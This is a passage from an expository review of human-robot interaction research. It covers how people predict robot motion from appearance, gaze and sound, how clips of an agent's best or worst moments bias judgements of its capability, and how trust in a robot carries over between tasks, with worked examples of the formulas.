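A companion study, *Movement kinematics affect action prediction* (Stadler, Springer and colleagues, 2012), reversed the design by keeping the appearance the same and changing the movement. People watched a human figure made of points of light that moved either naturally or artificially, with more uniform speeds and paths. Saygin and Stadler report that, with the artificial movement, people made the fewest errors when the action resumed too early in its course and the most when it resumed too late. Mechanical movement therefore shifted people's timing in the opposite direction from a mechanical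 appearance. Designers can't assume that making a robot look or move more like a human will remove the errors.

Human-like movement can also help observers infer things they cannot see directly. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which Sciutti and colleagues showed viewers videos of a person and the humanoid robot iCub lifting an object. The object always looked the same but weighed between 100 and 400 grams. The researchers had programmed iCub's movement to vary with the weight as a person's does, and viewers judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the person. They could do this only because of the programming. If a robot lifts a full jug and an empty one in the same way, viewers can't tell from its movement which is which.

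### Where a robot looks

A robot with a head can also show which object it is about to reach for by looking at that object. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022) found that people inferred what a human was looking at or about to do faster than they did with a humanlike robot. *Body Form Modulates the Prediction of Human and Artificial Behaviour* (Scandola, Cross and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether this depends on what else is in the scene. Its six experiments had more than 460 participants in total. On a screen, participants saw a human, a humanoid robot or a portable lectern behind a table. The human, robot or lectern turned in one direction, and participants pressed a key to say what it was going to do or what it was looking at.

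In the larger of two such experiments, participants saw a table with both an object to grasp and a speech bubble. They took 701 milliseconds to recognise that a human was going to grasp the object and 742 when it was a robot. With only the object on the table, the times were 694 and 714, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants were still slower with the lectern (752), so the lone object did more than draw attention to one side of the screen. The researchers suggest that people also consider whether what they are watching has a body that could grasp.

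In another experiment with a single object, people were still slightly faster with humans than with robots, by 13 milliseconds on average over all the actions. These differences are small. An arm moving at one metre per second travels about 4 cm in 41 milliseconds, the difference between humans and robots in the two-item scene. In all the experiments, accuracy did not depend on whether people were watching a human, a robot or the lectern.

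The practical advice from this work is more about the robot's surroundings than its face. In an article from the University of Hull, Emmanuele Tidoni, who worked on both studies, suggests that a robot picking one object out of many should position itself so that its grasping hand is close to that object. This would help a person predict the target, but the experiments did not test whether people could predict the arm's path, which was the problem with HERB.

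### Sound

The noise a robot makes also affects where people think its arm is. Currie, Giannaccini and Bach (2024), in *Sonic Sleight of Hand*, showed people short sequences of the humanoid robot Pepper reaching forward or drawing its hand back. The hand then vanished, and participants marked where they had last seen it. A motor sound accompanied each movement and stopped 100 milliseconds before or after the movement ended.

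In two experiments with more than 40 people each, participants placed the hand further along its path when the sound lasted longer, although the pictures were the same. In two smaller experiments, participants compared the hand's last position with a still picture. They tended to accept pictures that showed the hand slightly ahead of where it had been, and more so with the longer sound. People also judge other moving objects to be slightly ahead of their actual position, which helps them compensate for the time they need to react.

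Most participants did not notice that the sounds differed. The effect also stayed the same over as many as 288 trials, so repeated exposure did not correct the error, whereas the example videos did improve predictions of HERB. However, participants received no feedback on where the hand had been, and they might learn quickly if they reached for a real robot's hand and missed.

Motors and fans often start or stop at slightly different times from the arm's movement. A fan that runs on after the arm has stopped could make a reach seem longer than it was, so that people keep further away than necessary. A motor that goes quiet early is more worrying, because the reach will seem shorter and people may stand too close. The experiments don't show how large the error would be next to a real arm, since Currie and colleagues measured it on a screen, using sounds they had edited from recordings of other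 motors.

### Motion from learned policies

HERB chose movements that minimised a formula engineers had written, and each test situation had one correct answer. A robot with a learned policy may move differently each time it faces the same situation. One common type, the diffusion policy, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a series of actions, so different noise can lead to a different movement.

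Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, trained a diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations of an arm reaching for one of two objects. The demonstrations ranged from nearly straight paths to strongly curved ones, and the policy reproduced the whole range. The researchers then added small networks that steer the policy without retraining it. If the other object is close enough to cause confusion, the arm exaggerates its movement so that an observer can tell early which object it is reaching for. Otherwise it takes a direct path. Such steering might also make a learned policy easier to get used to, because it narrows the range of movements.

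Their main measures are formulas, one based on how far the arm stays from the wrong object and the other on the length of its path. The second assumes that people expect the most efficient path. The HERB experiments give a reason to check this assumption with observers, because people recognised the shoulder movement no better than chance even though it was efficient by the robot's own criterion. A short path is probably closer to what people expect than a strongly curved one, but measuring path length alone can't establish that.

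*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* also says that assuming people and robots share a cost function is convenient but restrictive. It proposes collecting the motions that people would choose or endorse in a given situation and using them to estimate what people find predictable. The robot could then refine this estimate from people's responses while it works. This method has not yet been tested. One obstacle is that newcomers find it difficult to demonstrate good motions for an arm with many joints, which is partly why Dragan and Srinivasa studied familiarization. People would find it easier to choose among videos, as they did in Dragan and Srinivasa's test.

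If a developer retrains a learned policy and the arm starts to swing out further, people accustomed to the old motion may keep standing where it used to be safe. Participants in the 2014 experiments never faced such a change, because each saw only one style of motion.

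## Judging a learned agent from clips of its best or worst moments

Dragan and Srinivasa picked example reaches from all over the table to teach people how HERB moves. Most people who watch robot clips see ones picked for other reasons. A company publishes the runs that went well, and an engineer looking for faults replays the ones that went badly. Either way, the viewer must judge a whole policy from a small and unusual part of its behaviour.

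*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020), the study researchers usually cite for this bias, concludes that people who see only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones can form wrong expectations of it. The participants watched videos of simulated agents playing a computer game, not of robots. But the agents had learned their policies, and the researchers knew exactly how well each one played, whereas people watching a video of a robot almost never know how well it performs.

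A behaviour summary is a small set of clips or states chosen to represent a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as an overview of a policy's strengths or weaknesses in a limited number of sequences. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a method that picks the moments where the choice of action matters most. Clips of this kind had helped people tell well-trained Pacman agents from poorly trained ones. Sequeira and Gervasio built on this method and wanted to know whether people could also tell what each agent was good and bad at.

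### Three agents that play Frogger

In Frogger, the player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen to the lily pads at the top. The frog has to cross a road full of cars, a strip of grass and then a river, where it must jump from log to log. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto the lily pads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives per game and loses one after using 100 moves without completing a level.

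The researchers trained three agents by trial and error for 2,000 games each. An agent gained 5,000 points for reaching a lily pad and normally lost 200 for dying. The "optimized" agent had the settings that worked best. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from more than twice as far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, so it learned to stay out of it. It usually crossed the road and stayed around the grass until a car hit it or it ran out of moves.

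After training, each agent played another 2,000 games as a test.

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The best player lost by far the most lives in the river, probably because it crossed the river far more often than the others and at higher speeds. This matters because the researchers used deaths to measure where an agent needed practice.

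### Choosing the clips

A program sorted the situations each agent had met by frequency, certainty and value. Frequency is how often the agent had been in a situation. Certainty is how consistently it made the same move there. The program measured this by how evenly the agent had spread its choices over the four moves, where *p* is the share of times it had chosen each one:

evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 4

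An agent that always makes the same move scores 0, and one that makes all four moves equally often scores 1. An agent that goes up 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time scores 0.68. A low score counts as a sign that the agent is certain, and a high score as a sign that it is uncertain.

A situation's value is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A situation is a maximum if its value is at least as high as that of every situation the agent has seen follow it, and a minimum if its value is at least as low as all of theirs.

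The study's "good" and "bad" moments are the maxima and minima of the agent's own value estimate. The optimized agent's maxima were on a log right in front of the lily pads. Its minima were the bottom corners of the screen and the starting position, where a new frog appears after either a death or a success. The fear-water agent's highest estimate was for the left edge of the screen, with the river ahead and a car behind, so a clip of its best moment showed a frog at the water's edge that was never going to reach a lily pad. Describing the study as a comparison of successes with failures therefore simplifies what the participants saw.

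The researchers made eleven kinds of summary from the test games. Six contained four clips of a single type: maxima, minima, certain moments, uncertain moments, frequent moments or infrequent moments. Three paired opposite types, with two clips of each. Another had one clip of each of the six types. The last was an unbroken run from a minimum to a maximum, up to 80 moves long. All the other clips lasted 21 moves, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. The researchers hid the score, the level and the remaining lives.

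### Watching three players at once

The researchers recruited 82 people online, explained the rules of Frogger and gave them a five-question quiz. They dropped five people who answered at most two questions correctly or finished the survey in under six minutes, which left 77. Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, picked at random, so between 36 and 50 people judged each kind. For each kind, participants watched videos of all three agents side by side.

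Participants then ticked the regions of the screen where each player normally spent more time and the regions where it needed more practice. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help to improve. The instructions were to judge how well each player could play in general, rather than how it had done in the clips.

The choice of clips accounted for between 32% and 40% of the variation in participants' ratings of the optimized and high-vision agents, but only 7% for the fear-water agent. Each agent's capability was the same whichever clips participants saw. Clips of minima and uncertain moments changed their answers the most. The effect of clip choice is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on any decision about which answers were right.

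### Comparing the judgements with the games

To find out which kinds of summary led to accurate judgements, Sequeira and Gervasio compared participants' answers with what happened in the test games. For the practice question, they calculated each of the four regions' share of participants' ticks and its share of the agent's deaths. They compared the two sets of shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They used the same measure to check whether participants had compared the three agents correctly, with shares based on the average ratings and on the agents' actual results.

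The table gives the divergences for six of the eleven kinds of summary. Lower numbers mean more accurate judgements.

| Clips | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Comparing agents: level | Comparing agents: need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Only minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
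| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of every type | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One unbroken run | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only the worst moments compared the agents badly and tended to think all three were equally poor. Clips of good moments distorted the comparison less. Clips of moments when the agent was certain, which the researchers also count as favourable, produced some of the most accurate comparisons in the study (0.09 for level and 0.02 for need for help). A manager who only has to choose the better of two policies might therefore do reasonably well with clips of both at their best.

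Judging one agent by itself is harder. Here the researchers treated the ratings and the game results as two bell curves and measured how far apart they were using the Hellinger distance, again from 0 to 1. For the question about advanced levels, the distance for the optimized agent was 0.27 after maxima and 0.56 after minima. For the high-vision agent, it was 0.95 after maxima and 0.48 after minima. Viewers judged the good player more accurately from its best moments and the mediocre one from its worst, as one would expect if they took the clips at face value.

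The researchers recommend mixing both extremes, and the mixture of frequent and infrequent moments did well on most measures, but mixing did not always help. Participants who saw maxima and minima together were very accurate about where the high-vision agent needed practice (0.03), but they were less accurate about the optimized agent (0.47) than participants who saw either type alone. Showing one clip of every type led to poor judgements. The researchers suspect that the variety confused people, and point out that half of the clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse.

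Some of these scores may reflect where the clips took place more than what viewers understood. The optimized agent's maxima happened on the river, where it also lost most of its lives, so a participant who only ticked the region shown in the clips would have scored well.

### The agent that no summary explained

None of the eleven kinds of summary gave participants an accurate picture of the fear-water agent's abilities. The divergence was at least 0.44 for the practice question, and the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 for the two ratings. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that the agent's behaviour was so limited that different clips looked much the same. Participants thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was jumping onto the logs.

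The scoring makes this failure look more complete than it was. It treated the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice, but the fear-water agent never died in the river because it never went in. Participants who correctly said it needed practice on the river therefore received lower accuracy scores.

The ratings have another problem. The squared Hellinger distance between two bell curves with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂ is

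*H*² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The fear-water agent never got past level 1 and lost all three lives in every test game, so its results had no spread. Because human ratings always vary a little, the square root approaches zero as σ₂ does, and *H* approaches 1. The distance would therefore have been close to 1 even if participants' average rating of this agent had been exactly right.

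Other results suggest that participants understood more. After seeing only minima or only frequent moments, they were accurate about where the agent spent its time (0.03 and 0.07). With most kinds of summary, they also rated it about right relative to the other two agents. They apparently noticed that the agent was weak and where it got stuck, but the study can't show whether they realised that it was avoiding the water. An engineer would need to know that, because more practice would not help an agent whose reward is wrong.

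### Confidence

Participants rated their confidence in their answers after each set of videos. Confidence varied little between the kinds of summary, and the overall effect was not significant by the study's criterion (*p* = 0.047, against a threshold of 0.01). Accuracy, however, varied widely. When participants compared the levels the agents could reach, the divergence was 0.00 after summaries of frequent moments and 0.92 after summaries of infrequent ones. Participants would therefore have had little reason to suspect that a summary had misled them.

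Participants were most confident after the single unbroken run and least confident after one clip of every type, which was indeed a poor summary. The unbroken run led to good comparisons between the agents, but also to a distance of 0.91 for the high-vision agent's ability to reach advanced levels. Viewers may find a continuous stretch of play convincing, whether or not it is typical, because they can follow it from beginning to end.

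Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) examined confidence more closely in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants had to work out each agent's goal from one of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53% of the time when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, and between 22.5% and 34.9% of the time with the other three types. They were often much too confident, and their overall ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

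When participants watched the videos, however, the answers they were more confident about were also more often right. When they read a description of the agent's next move, more confident answers were less often right. Confidence may therefore help indicate accuracy when people watch behaviour, at least if they rate each answer separately. In the Frogger study, participants gave a single confidence rating for all their answers about three agents.

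### What the Frogger study can show about over- and underestimation

The study measured the divergence between people's ratings and the agent's results, which shows how far apart they were but not which was higher. It therefore didn't directly measure whether good clips make people overestimate an agent and bad clips make them underestimate it, which is how this research is usually summarized. The divergence for the high-vision agent was large, at 0.95, and the natural reading is that people overestimated it after watching maxima, but the number alone can't establish that. The researchers do report that people appeared to underestimate the optimized agent after watching minima and uncertain moments.

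Even if the differences had a sign, whether participants overestimated an agent would depend on the scale. To compare ratings with game results, the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the scale for game levels ran from the fear-water agent's average of 1.0 to the optimized agent's 4.6. The high-vision agent, with an average of 2.0, would be at 0.28. Even a participant who neither agreed nor disagreed that it could reach advanced levels would be at 0.5, and would count as overestimating it. The question also did not define an advanced level.

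Comparing the agents can't settle the matter either, because the method that converts ratings into shares uses only the differences between ratings. If participants had rated all three agents one point too high, the shares would have been the same.

The study also had no group that saw randomly chosen clips or whole games, so it can compare one selection with another but can't measure how far any of them moved people from the opinion they would have formed by watching ordinary play. Participants saw the three agents side by side and may have rated each one partly by contrast with the others, which a person watching a single robot can't do.

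Participants did not know they were judging machines. The researchers wanted them to believe the agents were human, so the instructions called the agents "players". Participants were also told that the players were different in every set, so that they would not carry over what they had learned. These were sensible ways to isolate the effect of the clips, but they make the results harder to apply to robots. As Brooks argued, generalising from one performance works fairly well with people. A human player who reaches a lily pad has almost certainly understood the game, and one who stands at the water's edge is probably hesitating. Viewers who knew they were watching a trained program might have drawn more cautious conclusions or brought other expectations, such as that a computer doesn't make careless mistakes.

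### The arithmetic of selection

An invented example, which comes from none of these studies, shows how large the bias can be in principle. Suppose that a robot arm has tried 2,000 times to set down a vase, and a viewer sees four of the attempts. Beforehand, the viewer considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the clips were a random sample, the right estimate after *k* successes in *n* clips would be

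(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Four clips of successes give an estimated success rate of 5/6, or 83%, and four clips of failures give 1/6, or 17%. Someone who picks the clips can produce either estimate with the same arm. If its true success rate is 60%, 2,000 attempts provide about 1,200 successes and 800 failures to choose from. An arm that succeeds 10% or 95% of the time could supply the same clips, so an estimate that ignores how they were selected does not measure the arm's capability.

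Two successes and two failures give an estimate of 3/6, or 50%, again whatever the true success rate. A balanced summary therefore makes both excellent and terrible arms look mediocre. It may still help an engineer see how the arm succeeds and fails, but a user can't tell from it how often to expect each.

A viewer who knows how the clips were picked can correct for the selection. If the four successes are the best of eight attempts, then at least four of the eight succeeded. Any number of successes from four to eight is then equally likely, so the average is six and the estimated success rate is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 70%. If they are the best of 2,000, the viewer learns only that at least four of the 2,000 succeeded, which rules out almost no success rates.

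| What the viewer sees | Estimate if the viewer ignores selection | Estimate if the clips are the best or worst 4 of 8 | Estimate if they are the best or worst 4 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes | 83% | 70% | 50% |
| Four failures | 17% | 30% | 50% |

Experiments support the assumption that many viewers ignore how clips were selected, although real viewers don't start with every success rate equally likely or calculate their estimates. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that a substantial share of participants estimated the average of a whole population by averaging only the part they could see. Those experiments concerned information in general, not robots.

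A caption with the number of attempts and successes would remove most of the problem. "Four successes in eight attempts" gives an estimate of 50%, and "1,200 successes in 2,000 attempts" gives 60% with hardly any uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio similarly propose showing overall performance figures next to the clips, or a short description of what the clips represent, but they did not test this.

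### Studies since 2020

No published experiment seems to have repeated the Frogger study, either with the same agents or with a robot, though later experiments have tested related questions. *IxDRL* (2023) extends the study's analysis to neural-network policies but includes no user study.

Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, included the comparison with random clips that the Frogger study lacked. They took three versions of a policy that steers a simulated robot through a crowd, saved at different stages of training, and asked 40 people online to pick the better of two. Participants were right 54% of the time with random clips, hardly better than guessing, and 95% of the time with clips that a search program had picked because the two robots behaved very differently in them. Ranking all three was harder,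 and 30% managed it with the random clips and 65% with the selected ones.

Random clips are unbiased, but a handful of them can be nearly useless for choosing between two competent robots, because both handle ordinary situations well. Clips picked for contrast show which robot is better but exaggerate how often the difference matters. Someone deciding whether either robot is safe in a hospital corridor would still need its collision rate. After watching the random clips, 80% of participants in the study agreed that it was easy to tell the worst robot from the middle one, which is another reason to distrust confidence.

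Summaries of typical behaviour can also mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of simulated teams on 20 participants. People answered questions about teamwork better with a summary that showed how the agents coordinated than with one that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. The researchers point out that what each agent is most likely to do on its own may not add up to what the team is most likely to do.

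Written summaries are another alternative to clips. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants compared them with video highlights of simulated agents: one pursued its goal sensibly, one was short-sighted and one moved at random. About three-quarters of participants preferred the text. Overall, though, participants were not significantly better at identifying the right agent from text than from video, so their preference is not evidence that they understood more.

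Experiments with physical robots have come close to testing how people judge a learned agent from its best or worst moments, but have not tested it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real arm sometimes showed participants what it had learned before asking them for demonstrations, but it performed only one run, which nobody had selected from many. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used videos of a real arm failing in different ways, but a person had staged the failures by remote control.

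The largest relevant study, *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026), surveyed 9,341 people in six countries using demonstration videos of the kind that robotics organisations publish. Each person watched 12 videos, some computer-generated and the rest showing real robots from the Robotics & AI Institute, where Nakajima worked. For the real robots, participants judged whether the robot could do the task only in a laboratory or also in the real world, and which of three tasks, from easy to beyond its ability, it could manage.

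Without any further information, participants were right about the environment 46.1% of the time and about the tasks 27.9% of the time. Nakajima notes that they would have done better by guessing. Participants overestimated the robot in 43.5% of their answers about the environment and 35.0% of their answers about the tasks. At most about 10% of the environment answers could therefore have been underestimates, compared with 37% of the task answers. People probably underestimated what tasks the robots could do about as often as they overestimated it, so published videos do not seem to inflate every kind of belief about a robot.

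Half of the design resembled the captions Sequeira and Gervasio had in mind. One group saw a caption with every video except the last three. It disclosed any computer-generated images or remote control and explained how to recognise them. The captions raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the environment and 1.2 for the tasks. In the last three videos, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. People evidently need the information with every video, and even then it improves their estimates of capability only slightly.

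The captions did not cover how the videos were selected, however. Nakajima mentions showing only successful trials as one way videos mislead, but the experiment did not vary this. A viewer who learns that nobody was steering the robot still doesn't know whether the video shows its only attempt or the best of fifty.

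## Carrying a judgement from one task to another

Nakajima's participants watched robots and mostly misjudged which tasks the robots could do. The person deciding about the vase has only seen the arm carry cups, and so has the same problem. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019; first version 2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues measured how far people's opinion of a robot at one task carries over to other tasks.

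The study had 32 participants and covered two domains. For the household tasks, participants watched a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base, in a laboratory furnished like a studio flat. For the driving tasks, they wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. The driving results cover 31 people, because one failed the attention checks.

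### Two demonstrations and three ratings

Each domain had 12 tasks in two categories. Fetch's tasks were picking up and placing an object, such as an apple or a glass cup, and moving around the room, for example to the door or behind a walking person. The car's tasks were parking and handling junctions, roundabouts and lane merges. Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty into four groups of three. They agreed on the groups but disagreed about the order of difficulty within them. For example, some thought a lemon would be harder to pick up than a glass cup.

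Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to succeed at each of three tasks. Because these ratings concern whether the robot can do the task, they are close to a measure of perceived capability. Next, participants watched the robot either succeed at two tasks from one of the four groups or fail at both. Afterwards they rated the same three tasks again. One matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

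The researchers programmed every success and failure in advance and kept the failures mild so that participants would not lose all trust. In the failures, Fetch missed its grip or went to the wrong place, and the car parked in the wrong position or drove off the road and stopped.

### What carried over

Participants' trust carried over much more between similar tasks. In the household domain, their trust in a task from the same category as the demonstrations differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task from the other category. The demonstrations also changed ratings more for tasks in their own category.

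Ratings in the other category changed too, though by less. Someone who saw Fetch miss an apple became slightly more doubtful that it could find the door, although separate software planned the arm's movements and the route across the room. The added doubt could be reasonable, because a robot that fails at one job may be badly maintained in general.

After successful demonstrations, trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving domain, ratings differed from those for the demonstrated task by 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household tasks, but their printed averages (2.0 for easier and 0.5 for harder) show the opposite and are probably swapped. Only half of the participants saw successes, so the comparison includes about 16 people in each domain. After failures, doubt seemed to carry over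 more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

Participants also completed a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the robot. Their scores correlated very strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with how much they trusted it to do tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with how much they trusted it to do tasks from the other category. If a company asks its staff whether they trust a robot, their answers may therefore mainly reflect how much they trust it to do the kinds of jobs they have seen it do.

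Because the outcomes were scripted, Fetch had no real success rate with lemons to compare with the ratings. The study therefore shows how people generalise from one task to another, but not whether they generalise too much. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was shaped like the soda bottle. That is sensible reasoning about a gripper, but a learned policy may handle the two objects very differently, for instance if it was trained on many clear bottles and no shiny cans.

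More recent work also treats trust as varying between tasks. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment with two different kinds of task, because ratings based on a single task can overstate or understate trust.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Chen and colleagues' model represented a person's trust in a robot as a single number. Soh and colleagues replaced that number with a function τ(*x*) that gives a trust level between 0 and 1 for each task *x*. They built several versions, and the easiest to follow is based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

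The model first needs to know which tasks are alike. The researchers converted each task description, such as "Pick and place a glass cup", into 50 numbers by averaging word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The model compresses these 50 numbers into three coordinates, so that every task becomes a point in a space. It learns from participants' ratings how to do this, and the researchers did not give it the categories or levels of difficulty. The similarity of two tasks depends on the distance *d* between their points:

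*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−*d*²)

This is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for tasks that are far apart.

Each task also has a score μ(*x*), which can be any number. When the person sees the robot attempt a task, the model changes the scores of all the tasks at once:

μnew(*x*) = μold(*x*) + γ *k*(*x*, *x*seen)

The quantity γ is positive after a success and negative after a failure, and it is larger in magnitude when the outcome was unexpected. Because γ is multiplied by *k*, the observation affects similar tasks most. The model's uncertainty about those tasks also falls, so further observations of the same kind change their scores less.

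Finally, the model converts the score into a level of trust:

τ(*x*) = Φ(μ(*x*) / σ(*x*))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(*x*) is larger when the person is less certain about the task. In this simplest form, every score starts at zero, so trust starts at 0.50.

The table applies these formulas to the arm and the vase. The distances are invented, and the noise and the initial uncertainty are both set to 1.

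| Task | Distance from the cup task | Similarity | Trust after the arm carries a cup | Trust after it drops the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cup again | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The vase | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Driving to the door | 1.52 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In this form, a success with the cup raises trust with the vase exactly as much as a success with the vase would raise trust with the cup. Participants' trust, however, carried over better to easier tasks. A second version therefore starts as if the person had already seen the robot succeed at one point in the space and fail at another, and training determines where these two points are. Trust in a task near the imagined failure starts low and needs more evidence to rise.

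### How well the model predicted people's ratings

Soh and colleagues tested the models by leaving out three participants at a time and predicting their ratings, and by leaving out one task at a time and predicting everyone's ratings of it. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. "Function over tasks" is the version with the imagined success and failure.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
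|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One number for the whole robot | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Function over tasks | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Function over tasks, plus a neural network | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

An error of 0.16 is about one point on the original seven-point scale. The function over tasks had a consistently lower error than the single number, but only by 0.02 to 0.04, or up to about a fifth of a point. The last version, which includes a small neural network that can adjust the Bayesian update, had the lowest average error in all four columns. This fits the researchers' view that people don't revise their trust exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

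The model's word vectors are a weak point because they reflect how people use words and contain nothing about what is physically possible. After a person has seen the robot steer around obstacles, for example, the model predicts that their trust in it to "Navigate to the moon" will be 0.83. For tasks like those in the study, a company could still use such a model to estimate which beliefs a demonstration will create, but it would have to test the robot to find out whether those beliefs are true.

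### Four drones

A robot's record also depends on which jobs it attempts. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with an online game about a simulated drone. They told 200 of their 400 participants that a robot controlled the drone, and the other 200 that another player did. The same software controlled it in both groups.

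The four types of drone combined high or low capability with high or low appetite for risk. In the first task, the drone looked for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. The high-capability drones succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The low-capability drones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

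To set the appetite for risk, Xie and colleagues used a formula from economics for the value *U* that a drone places on an outcome *o*:

*U*(*o*) = (1 − exp(−α*o*)) / α

With α = 0.8, the drone is cautious, because each additional target is worth much less than the one before. With α = −0.2, it takes risks, because each additional target is worth more than the one before. Suppose a skilled drone can look for two targets in clear weather or four in a thunderstorm (the numbers of targets are invented). For the cautious drone, two certain targets are worth 1.00 and a 66% chance of four is worth 0.66 × 1.20 = 0.79, so it chooses the clear weather. For the risk-taking drone, the values are 2.46 and 0.66 × 6.13 = 4.04, so it chooses the thunderstorm.

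Each participant worked with only one type of drone. In each of five rounds, they predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed, then either let it decide or gave up points to steer it themselves, and saw the result. They then did two more tasks, mapping and firefighting, without seeing the results. At the end, they chose which of four descriptions fitted the drone.

| Actual drone | Told it was a robot: correct | Most common mistake | Told it was a person: correct | Most common mistake |
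|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, risk-taking | 65% | Skilled, cautious (20%) | 75% | Skilled, cautious (15%) |
| Skilled, cautious | 57.5% | Skilled, risk-taking (25%) | 72.5% | Skilled, risk-taking (17.5%) |
| Unskilled, risk-taking | 70% | Skilled, risk-taking (12.5%) | 65% | Skilled, risk-taking (27.5%) |
| Unskilled, cautious | 52.5% | Skilled, cautious (22.5%) | 25% | Skilled, cautious (52.5%) |

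Participants recognised the unskilled, cautious drone least often. Among those who thought they were playing with a person, a quarter identified it correctly, the rate expected from guessing, and more than half thought it was skilled and cautious. About three-quarters of each group noticed that it was cautious, so their mistakes were mainly about its skill.

The confusion was much weaker among people who thought they were dealing with a robot. Even so, 32.5% of them described the unskilled, cautious drone as highly capable, compared with 20% for the unskilled drone that took risks. Each group had only about 50 people for each type of drone, so these percentages are rough.

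### How caution can look like skill

Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the confusion. Participants saw only one type of drone, so they had nothing to compare it with, and a cautious drone succeeds more often because it picks safer options. For example, an unskilled drone that flies only in clear weather has the same 66% success rate as a skilled drone that flies only in thunderstorms.

The same thing can happen with less extreme differences in skill. In this invented example, an unskilled robot succeeds at 60% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, while a skilled robot succeeds at 75% and 90%. A cautious robot chooses a hard task one time in ten, and a bold one nine times in ten.

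| Robot | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Share of attempts that are hard | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, cautious | 60% | 80% | 10% | 78% |
| Unskilled, bold | 60% | 80% | 90% | 62% |
| Skilled, cautious | 75% | 90% | 10% | 88.5% |
| Skilled, bold | 75% | 90% | 90% | 76.5% |

The unskilled, cautious robot has a slightly better record than the skilled, bold one, although it is worse at both kinds of task. An observer who counts successes will choose the wrong robot. If a supervisor then assigns the cautious robot only hard tasks, its success rate will fall from 78% to 60%.

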